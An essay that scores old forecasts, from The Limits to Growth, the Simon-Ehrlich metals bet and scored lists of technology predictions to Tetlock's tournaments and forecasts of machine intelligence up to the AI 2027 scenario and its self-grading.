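The standard run in *The Limits to Growth* assumes that the world keeps developing much as it had until 1970. Industrial output per person peaks early in the twenty-first century as mining absorbs more and more capital. Farms then get less fertilizer and machinery, food per person falls, and around the middle of the century population begins to fall because more people die. Doubling the initial resources makes growth last longer, but pollution then ends it. Other runs, with early limits on births and investment, do not end in collapse.

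*The Limits to Growth* presented these runs as scenarios, not exact predictions. But it also made a conditional forecast that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072. Palladium counts the book among the failed prophecies because food, metals and fuels are more abundant than in 1972. That abundance is evidence against the pessimists, but the standard run also shows growth continuing for decades after 1972, so abundance in 2000 could not refute that run.

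### Reserves that grew

The book's treatment of particular minerals is easier to check. Its authors calculated that known reserves of chromium would last 420 years at the current rate of use. If use grew by 2.6% a year, however, they would last only

ln(0.026 × 420 + 1) ÷ 0.026 ≈ 95 years

and five times the reserves would last only 154 years. The mathematics is correct and still surprises people. It depends on treating the reserves as fixed, or at most five times as large as they seemed.

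Reserves are the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when someone finds more ore or a cheaper way to dig. According to the Hoover Institution, the world had 19 billion tonnes of iron ore reserves in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tonnes over the next fifty years, and still had reserves of 140 billion tonnes in 2000. Together, the ore mined and the reserves remaining were more than nine times the 1950 reserves, so for iron even the fivefold allowance was too low.

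In 1973, a team at the University of Sussex found that the collapse in the MIT model did not occur if technology for finding and saving resources and for controlling pollution improved continuously by 1% or 2% a year. If output grows by 2% a year while the resources needed for each unit of output fall by 2%, total use hardly changes. The MIT team thought it reckless to assume that such improvements would always arrive in time. That is a fair point about planning, but the forecast still depends on how fast technology improves, which the model does not explain.

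### Fifty years of comparisons

In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared three of the book's scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000. He found that the standard run fitted the data better than the runs with rapid technical progress or deliberate stabilisation. In 2014 he extended the comparison to 2010 and suggested that the early stages of collapse might be near.

Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a later version of the model. The closest fits were now a run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and a run with very rapid technical progress, in which growth slows without a full collapse. Her data could not yet distinguish between the two. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the historical record as closely as possible. The adjusted model still produced overshoot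 and collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before.

Critics reply that a match between the data and the collapse scenarios before the turning point is weak evidence that a collapse is coming. Population, output and pollution all rose between 1970 and 2020 in those scenarios, but they would also have risen if growth were going to continue for another two centuries. If collapse and continued growth made the observed data about equally likely, the data give little reason to prefer either theory. Nebel's adjusted model is even weaker evidence, because the team chose its parameters to fit the past and kept the structure that produces the collapse.

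The comparisons do show that the team had a reasonable idea of how quickly population and industry would grow, which many forecasters of the time did not. The original standard run is now becoming testable. Turner read it as showing industrial output per person falling from about 2015, and that has not happened. Supporters can switch to the run with doubled resources, as Herrington's results suggest, but a forecast is somewhat less convincing whenever its defenders have to choose a later version. The broader claim about limits before 2072 is still open.

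### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to any shortage by using less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling, and that prices would end up lower than before. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket was higher in September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was lower.

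Ehrlich lost and sent a cheque for $576.07. Reason reports that the basket had fallen in price by more than half, which misreads the payment. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) gives the figures needed to check it:

- price of the basket in 1980: $1,000
- the same amount after 57.4% inflation: $1,574
- actual price in 1990: about $1,004

The difference is $570, and a slightly higher inflation figure would account for the remaining six dollars. The payment was in 1990 dollars, so the real fall was 570 ÷ 1,574, or 36%.

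Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet from every starting year between 1900 and 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade from 1980 was among his fifteen worst, and the decade from 1998, when China's growth pushed up metal prices, was his best. But neighbouring bets share nine of their ten years, so the 99 results amount to only about ten independent ones, and six wins out of ten would prove little about either man's theory.

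*Luck or Insight?*, published by Human Progress, a site that campaigns for Simon's view, reverses the result. It divides the price of the metals by workers' hourly pay and finds that Simon wins 54.2% of the time, and that an hour's pay bought nearly eight times as much metal in 2019 as in 1900. But the two men bet on prices adjusted for inflation. Wages have risen faster than inflation, so a metal whose price only kept up with inflation would still count as cheaper by this measure. Excluding years in which the paper counts the United States as being at war raises Simon's share to 69.9%, but it also removes much of the price boom of the 2000s.

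Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that Simon and Ehrlich would each have won about half the time if they had bet on each metal in each decade. Since 1900, the real prices of the five metals have hardly changed, while yearly world production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Ehrlich's theory can't easily explain that. Simon's stronger claim, that shortages leave prices lower than before, doesn't fit flat prices very well either, but he was right about the main point, that people would adapt fast enough to keep up with an enormous rise in demand.

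The bet was also a poor test of Ehrlich's views because his main prediction was about food. He agreed to bet on metals, over a period so short that booms and recessions affected prices more than geology did.

### Why ozone was different

Simon's kind of adaptation depends on prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives everyone who buys or mines it a reason to act. Pollution usually has no price, so that reason is missing. Coale said in 1968 that even a much smaller American population could poison its air and water if nobody restricted what people discharged. Palladium credits the normal operation of industry with cleaning up the smog and the rivers, but also says that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s.

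Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the clearest case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine there. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule and is then free to break up another, so one atom can destroy many thousands of molecules. Because nobody pays for ozone, a factory owner earned nothing by protecting it.

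This warning meets the conditions for a self-defeating forecast much better than Ehrlich's does. The danger was real, since British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and measurements soon showed that chlorine was the cause. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 because of the warning. It at first required rich countries only to halve production, but later amendments ended production almost everywhere. This seems to have been enough, because chlorine levels in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and have been falling since.

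Ozone depletion was an easier problem to solve than feeding the world or replacing fossil fuels. A small number of companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Molina and Rowland had also identified the chemicals that destroyed ozone and explained how, so governments knew what to stop and scientists could measure whether stopping it worked. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in about 2066.

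## Lists of predictions that have been scored

Most of the episodes described so far, like Ehrlich's famines, are famous. A few researchers have instead scored every item on a list of old predictions. They report hit rates from 3% to 100%, and much of the spread comes from how they chose the predictions and what they counted as a hit.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, and the book made him the leading professional futurist of his time.

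Richard Albright scored the list in 2002 with a panel of eight experts from industry and universities. Each expert graded the items independently on a five-point scale:

1. a remarkable prediction that came true
2. a good prediction that came true
3. not yet
4. just wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45% of the items counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was 2 or lower. The panel gave its best grades to cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence.

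The averaging rule can produce odd outcomes. If four judges call an item remarkable and four say it has not happened yet, the average is exactly 2 and the item passes. Muehlhauser doubts that this changed the overall results much.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) quotes Albright's finding that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in all other fields. If a fifth of the forecasts were in computing and communications, for example, about 36% of the rest would have to be correct to give 45% overall.

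Albright suggested that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't tell a forecaster beforehand which trends will last. For example, orders for nuclear reactors were also rising steeply in 1967, but that trend didn't last.

Muehlhauser did not rescore the list because he thought Albright's method was sound enough. Instead, he asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that one could find responsible people to argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen or that they thought 90 to 95 of them had a good chance of happening.

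Muehlhauser prefers the bolder reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so he infers that they must have put every item on the main list above 83%. This inference is a little too strict, since they may have been comparing the two lists as wholes. But even an average of 75% would have been far too high. Someone who gave every item 90% would have had a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 50%.

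Overconfidence is different from ignorance, though. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items, so it is hard to say whether 45% was a good result.

### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he half remembered the phrase "Big Three", searched for it and took the names that came up.

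Karnofsky asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to score predictions from the three writers' nonfiction only. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of that nonfiction. Contractors then marked each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss, and graded its difficulty from 1 to 5. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky used only predictions with a horizon of at least thirty years.

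| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if they count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky relies on the higher rates and calls the overall record "mediocre" but not "hopeless". Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), reaches much the same conclusion.

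Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, leaving out an ambiguous one, and some of his correct predictions were safe, such as that nobody would travel through time.

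Karnofsky's figures also provide a test of the EUISS claim that people's responses to a technology are harder to foresee than the technology itself. Arb separated predictions purely about what technology could do from those about its interaction with the economy or culture. Across the three writers, 110 of 216 purely technological predictions (51%) were right, compared with 61 of 173 predictions about interaction (35%). Clarke made most of these predictions, but the gap appears for each writer and is widest for Asimov (73% against 32%). Part of the gap may arise because scorers can more easily agree that a gadget exists than that it changed how people live. Still, these figures are better evidence for the claim than the examples of Concorde and text messaging.

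The three writers may be a slightly less neutral sample than Karnofsky hoped. Readers tend to stop reading authors whose predictions have come to look silly, so decent foresight may have helped these three stay famous. Asimov in particular often gave interviews about the future.

### Weapons for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher success rate. They searched works from 1990 to 2000 for forecasts of military technology in 2020 and chose five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. They discarded vague statements and kept 81 forecasts, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground.

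Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, with partial credit. When the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing rating and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable raters. The average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found the same pattern.

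The scoring rule was generous because it counted a technology if a complete system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army had bought it. But Kott and Perconti made the scoring harsher by removing the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". They also published in 2018, two years before the forecasts fell due.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. Different scoring rules explain some of the gap. Fye's team counted a forecast as a success only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 therefore had to come true between 2004 and 2016, and a technology that arrived in 2000 counted as a miss. Kott and Perconti accepted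 any predicted technology that existed by 2020, however early it had arrived.

Their average also combines forecasters who contradicted one another. One statement on the list predicts that combat aircraft will have lasers that can destroy other aircraft, and another predicts that laser weapons will not be available on ground or air platforms. Two more statements contradict each other about electromagnetic guns. These four make up nearly half of the weakest category, weapons aimed at visible targets, which scored 0.50. A list with many such pairs will score about half whatever happens, so its score is a poor measure of how well any one forecaster did.

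Kott and Perconti admit a more serious limitation, that they did not count new technologies nobody had predicted. A forecaster could score perfectly under their rule and still fail to predict the most important weapon of the next war.

### Mediocre or poor

A software engineer who graded futurists in an online essay judged them much more harshly than Karnofsky did. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that many had made predictions too vague or too far in the future to score. Among the rest, he rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%.

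For comparison he added people he remembered as good predictors, which he acknowledged was a biased choice. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions, most of them for the next five to ten years, and got about half right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. The engineer concluded that good predictors know their subject in detail and study their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. Dixon, for example, was roughly right in 1998 that phone lines would become cheaper, but wrong that homes would therefore have a great many of them by 2005.

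So the two men graded very different people. Professional futurists make their living from bold visions, and many of them claim to have been right before. Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims, which gives him an excellent record but offers hardly any picture of the future. Karnofsky's writers fall somewhere in between.

They also handle unclear claims differently. Karnofsky leaves near misses out of his percentages, but the engineer counts them as misses and refuses to score a claim that something "may" happen. Counting every unclear case as a miss would lower Asimov's score by nine percentage points (see the last column of the table). Even a single prediction can be scored in several ways. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across the continent, which is wrong if read literally. Arb marked this as right, then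 decided to call it ambiguous after a reader objected, which would remove it from Karnofsky's percentage.

The verdict on one of Clarke's predictions from 1964 depends heavily on how the scorer reads it. He wrote that communications satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. He also wrote that, "perhaps only fifty years from now", people could conduct business from Tahiti or Bali "just as well" as from London.

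Karnofsky scores this prediction as correct. He assumes that "conducting business" means something like making a business call, not working remotely with no loss of productivity. He also lists the prediction under the year 2000, although Clarke was looking fifty years ahead, to 2014. On Karnofsky's reading, Clarke was right by either date for most places where people live.

The engineer grades predictions as written, so this one fails. In 2014 a translator could work from Bali about as well as from London, but a banker whose clients expected to meet her could not, and her London colleagues would be starting work as her afternoon ended. An even stricter grader would object to the prediction's mention of satellites, because undersea cables carry most intercontinental calls and data.

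Judging the prediction literally seems too harsh, since Clarke foresaw something true and important. But people could already make international business calls in 1964, so Karnofsky's reading makes the prediction more accurate partly by making it less interesting. Arb first graded the prediction as hard and later lowered its difficulty to 3 out of 5, a change Karnofsky disagreed with.

Kurzweil is the only forecaster both men discuss. Karnofsky cites a project in which volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, and reports that 52% were false. The engineer replies that 52% is the share of ratings, not of predictions, and that the volunteers chose which predictions to skip. He averaged the ratings for each prediction and found only 3 out of 105 whose average rounded to "true". That test is demanding, because a prediction that eight raters out of ten call "true" and two call "false"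 averages 1.8 on the project's five-point scale, which rounds to "weakly true". The success rate was probably low, but 3% understates it.

Finally, Karnofsky and the engineer use different standards of comparison. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and asks whether casual guesses by thoughtful people were hopeless. He thinks current forecasts of advanced AI rest on much more careful work, so they would deserve attention even if they were only as good as Asimov's. The engineer compares the futurists with specialists and with their own publicity, which credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy. He also doubts that the extra care helps much, arguing that if a model's answer depends mainly on one guessed number, it is no more reliable than the guess.

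Karnofsky makes the stronger case that long-range prediction isn't hopeless, because several of Asimov's detailed and surprising claims came true after half a century. But Karnofsky's hit rates come mostly from undated and loosely worded claims, so they can't show that a precise, dated forecast has anything like a 50% chance of being right.

### Forecasts with probabilities

Political forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 avoid part of this dispute because the forecasters gave probabilities. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed these forecasts, which looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They deliberately chose slow-changing subjects, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders run.

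Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. On subjects where specialists had no advantage even in short-range predictions, accuracy also fell faster as predictions looked further ahead. One likely reason specialists did better on nuclear weapons is that a country needs many years and large facilities to build a bomb, so a specialist in 1988 had evidence about Pakistan and North Korea that a generalist lacked. Many of the border changes happened in quick succession when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up.

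Good scores are easy to get on such questions. If two countries out of thirty candidates build a bomb within 25 years, someone who gives every country a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.07 without identifying either. The comparison between specialists and generalists is therefore more informative than the scores, and it shows that some knowledge remains useful for 25 years, at least on one slow-moving subject. In his earlier research, Philip Tetlock had found that experts' accuracy on a wider range of political and economic questions fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

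Open Philanthropy supported the analysis by Tetlock and colleagues, and Muehlhauser and Karnofsky both worked there, so much of the recent evidence on long-range forecasting has ties to one grantmaker.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament on threats to human survival. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in a particular threat. Participants gave probabilities, argued in teams and revised their answers. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others published the initial results in 2025. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

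The institute checked the tournament's short-range questions in 2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. On four questions about AI performance in mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025.

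The four results were not independent, because faster progress in language models raised all four scores. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, a set of 10% forecasts would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing on all of them. Still, the mistake was about a capability, and the older lists suggest that forecasters usually do comparatively well at predicting capabilities.

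### From three years to eighty

The short-range results do little to settle which group is right about extinction. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a total risk of 6% gives a 99.76% chance of surviving the first three years, and a total of 1% gives 99.96%. Three years without extinction therefore favour the lower estimate by only about 1.002 to 1.

Accuracy on other questions is more useful, because it shows whether a forecaster is well informed and states probabilities honestly. But the two groups did about equally well overall, so their records give no general reason to prefer either. The experts were less wrong about AI, which is some reason to trust them more on how quickly it will improve. It is a much weaker reason to trust their estimate of extinction, which also depends on what people and governments would do with very capable systems. The tournament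 has not yet tested forecasts of that.

Superforecasters also earned their reputations mostly on questions that were resolved within about a year, so they could learn from frequent corrections, which nobody can do with forecasts for 2100.

*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, an essay on a tournament's early results, argues that long-range answers "read more like opinion polls" than forecasts because so many conditions can change along the way. That is a fair description for now, but people could have dismissed the 25-year forecasts from 1988 on the same grounds until 2013, and on nuclear weapons the specialists turned out to know more than the generalists. Those specialists could study countries that had already built a bomb or given up trying, whereas forecasters of human extinction have no earlier cases to study.

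## Forecasts of machine intelligence, from Turing to AI 2027

Writers imagined machines replacing humanity long before anyone had built a computer. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, wrote in a Christchurch newspaper that people were "creating our own successors". According to *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), he reasoned that machines were improving much faster than plants or animals, so they would one day stand above people as people stand above horses and dogs. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed and repair them, but he noticed that machines were already helping to make other machines.

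In George Eliot's essay *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), two friends argue about whether machines could supersede people. Trost is sure they can't, because machines stop when people stop tending them. The narrator replies that machines need less and less tending and may eventually repair and reproduce themselves. Neither Butler nor Eliot gave a date, so nothing that has happened since can prove them wrong.

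### Fifty years, ten years, twenty years

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. He expected that in about fifty years, a computer with a memory of about a billion binary digits would do so well that an average interrogator would choose correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

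No program could do this in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, published the results of five-minute tests in which interrogators talked with a person and a machine. When they told OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 to play a character, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late. He also underestimated the memory needed. Meta's Llama 3.1, which passed too, stores 405 billion numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times as much memory as he predicted. He was closer about the method, since he suggested building a machine that learns as a child does.

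Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four forecasts about what computers would do within ten years. Simon presented them in a talk in 1957, and the two men published the talk the next year.

| A computer would | Closest event so far | Delay after 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| become world chess champion | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years |
| discover and prove an important new theorem | a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996 | 29 years |
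| write music that critics value | David Cope's programs imitated Bach from the 1980s, and critics disagreed about the results | about 20 years, disputed |
| provide the form of most theories in psychology | none | still wrong |

Early researchers cared about chess because they expected a champion program to reveal how people think. But Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second, which gave no such insight, and it could do nothing except play chess.

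Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years failed, whether it is dated to 1960 or 1965. Most writers use 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, uses 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines would match people in every way, because Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. That reading seems too generous, because people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do. The passage was still a rather good forecast of employment, since machines took over much routine work while service jobs multiplied.

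The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, forecast a machine clever enough to design better machines, which would set off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he guessed this would happen in 1978, 16 years later. In 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years, which was 24 years away.

In March 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. Thirty years later, in March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4. It could pass law exams but was far from superhuman at most work, so Vinge's forecast failed on any ordinary reading. He had also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

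### How strong the early hype was

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many old predictions. He concludes that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

His best example is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print. The reporter also described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as hurrying from office to office, and misnamed Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled that he had believed an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, though the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him citing that range is from 1981. Minsky was certainly optimistic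 in 1967, when he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

The optimists were also a minority, at least by the end of this period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Most early papers gave no timetable, and pessimists may have had less reason to publish one.

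Experts have not continuously promised human-level AI since the 1950s. After about 1973, few discussed it as something they might soon see, and Muehlhauser's collection contains only three individual forecasts of it from 1971 to 1992. The second wave of hype, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task, such as configuring orders for computers. Senior AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues about excessive expectations.

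### Always twenty years away?

According to a well-known joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this against 95 predictions that gave a date and found that over a third placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise didn't help.

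In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, showed that the comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column recording how people reached their predictions as one recording who was an expert. They agreed she was right.

The mistake doesn't affect the cluster around twenty years, but Muehlhauser gives a reason to distrust that too. Of the 65 forecasts in the collection he examined, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The interviews alone supplied 23. A person who said "twenty years" in 2011 meant 2031, which hasn't arrived. A cluster of such answers, given by one group of people at about the same time, can't show that the predicted date keeps receding.

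Repeated surveys are better evidence. AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answers:

- 2016: 2061, or 45 years away
- 2022: 2059, or 37 years away
- 2023: 2047, or 24 years away
- December 2024: 2042, or 18 years away

In surveys, the predicted wait for machine intelligence shrank by 27 years over eight years. If the joke that it is always the same number of years away were right, the wait would have stayed the same. However, only about 10% of those invited to the latest survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

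### What the sceptics got wrong

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, argued in 1960 that high-quality translation without human help was impossible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," about a boy's toy box. A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought a computer would need an encyclopedia of such facts, and that nobody could give it one. Language models now translate the sentence correctly. They learned something like that encyclopedia from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which didn't exist in 1960.

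In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong eighteen years later. Go players expected computers to take much longer to master their game because it has far more possible moves. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. It used neural networks trained to judge positions, so it needed to search only a small fraction of the possible moves.

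Hubert Dreyfus's claims are harder to judge. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research to be misguided, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Many of Dreyfus's claims are now false if taken literally, because he often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. He also pointed out that no program could play even amateur chess. This was fair in 1965, but within two years a program had beaten him.

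Bar-Hillel, Hofstadter and Hut all saw correctly what existing methods could not do, but assumed that nobody would find better ones. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, avoided this mistake in 1961. He said that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. This describes modern neural networks well, though Shannon expected little from that line of research for a decade or two, and it took about five decades to succeed.

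Sceptics who set a deadline did better. In 1968 the Scottish chess player David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and lost to a program in 1989. Someone who predicted every year from 1957 to 2010 that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years would have been right every time, but would have had no warning of the change when it came.

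### What 2026 Looks Like

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story that described the next five years of AI year by year. He later worked at OpenAI. These are its main claims:

| Claim in *What 2026 Looks Like* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| by 2022, companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | right |
| the largest training run up to 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | about right, by outside estimates |
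| the hype begins to fade in 2024 | wrong, since users and investment kept growing |
| the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | right, but it happened in late 2022 |
| in 2025, AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | right, but it happened in late 2022 |
| AI propaganda grows and divides the internet into separate camps | mostly wrong so far |
| AI assistants arrive in 2026 | right, if slightly late |

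This is an excellent record for such a detailed five-year forecast. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before conceding several of the misses above. Alexander had helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he was not a neutral judge.

The two clearest errors concern how people would respond, while the claims about what the models could do were right or too cautious. The scored lists in the previous section show the same pattern. The chip controls are an exception, because Kokotajlo foresaw a government's reaction. But people remember the story because it came true, and nobody has counted the forecasts from 2021 that failed.

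### How the authors graded AI 2027

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own programming in early 2027, uses AI to speed up AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, though his median had moved to 2028 by the time it was published. The story was thus a scenario in the sense used here, but its lead author considered it roughly the central case.

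*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, scored the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. If a quantity reaches some level in six months in the scenario but takes nine in reality, the pace is 6/9, or about 67%.

The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than predicted. AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

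Overall, the project put the pace at about 65%. In July 2026 it added that the figure now looked more like 75%. These numbers allow a simple projection. The scenario's takeoff, from automated programming to superintelligence, fills 2027, so it begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or the end of 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or the middle of 2029

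At 75%, the takeoff would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. But this assumes a constant pace, and growth in computing power and staff was expected to slow. Allowing for that moved the 65% projection to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### What self-grading leaves open

The method of combining the grades changes the overall score by nearly as much as anything that happened in 2025. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. It is reasonable not to count computing power seven times, and the project chose the method that gave its own scenario a lower score.

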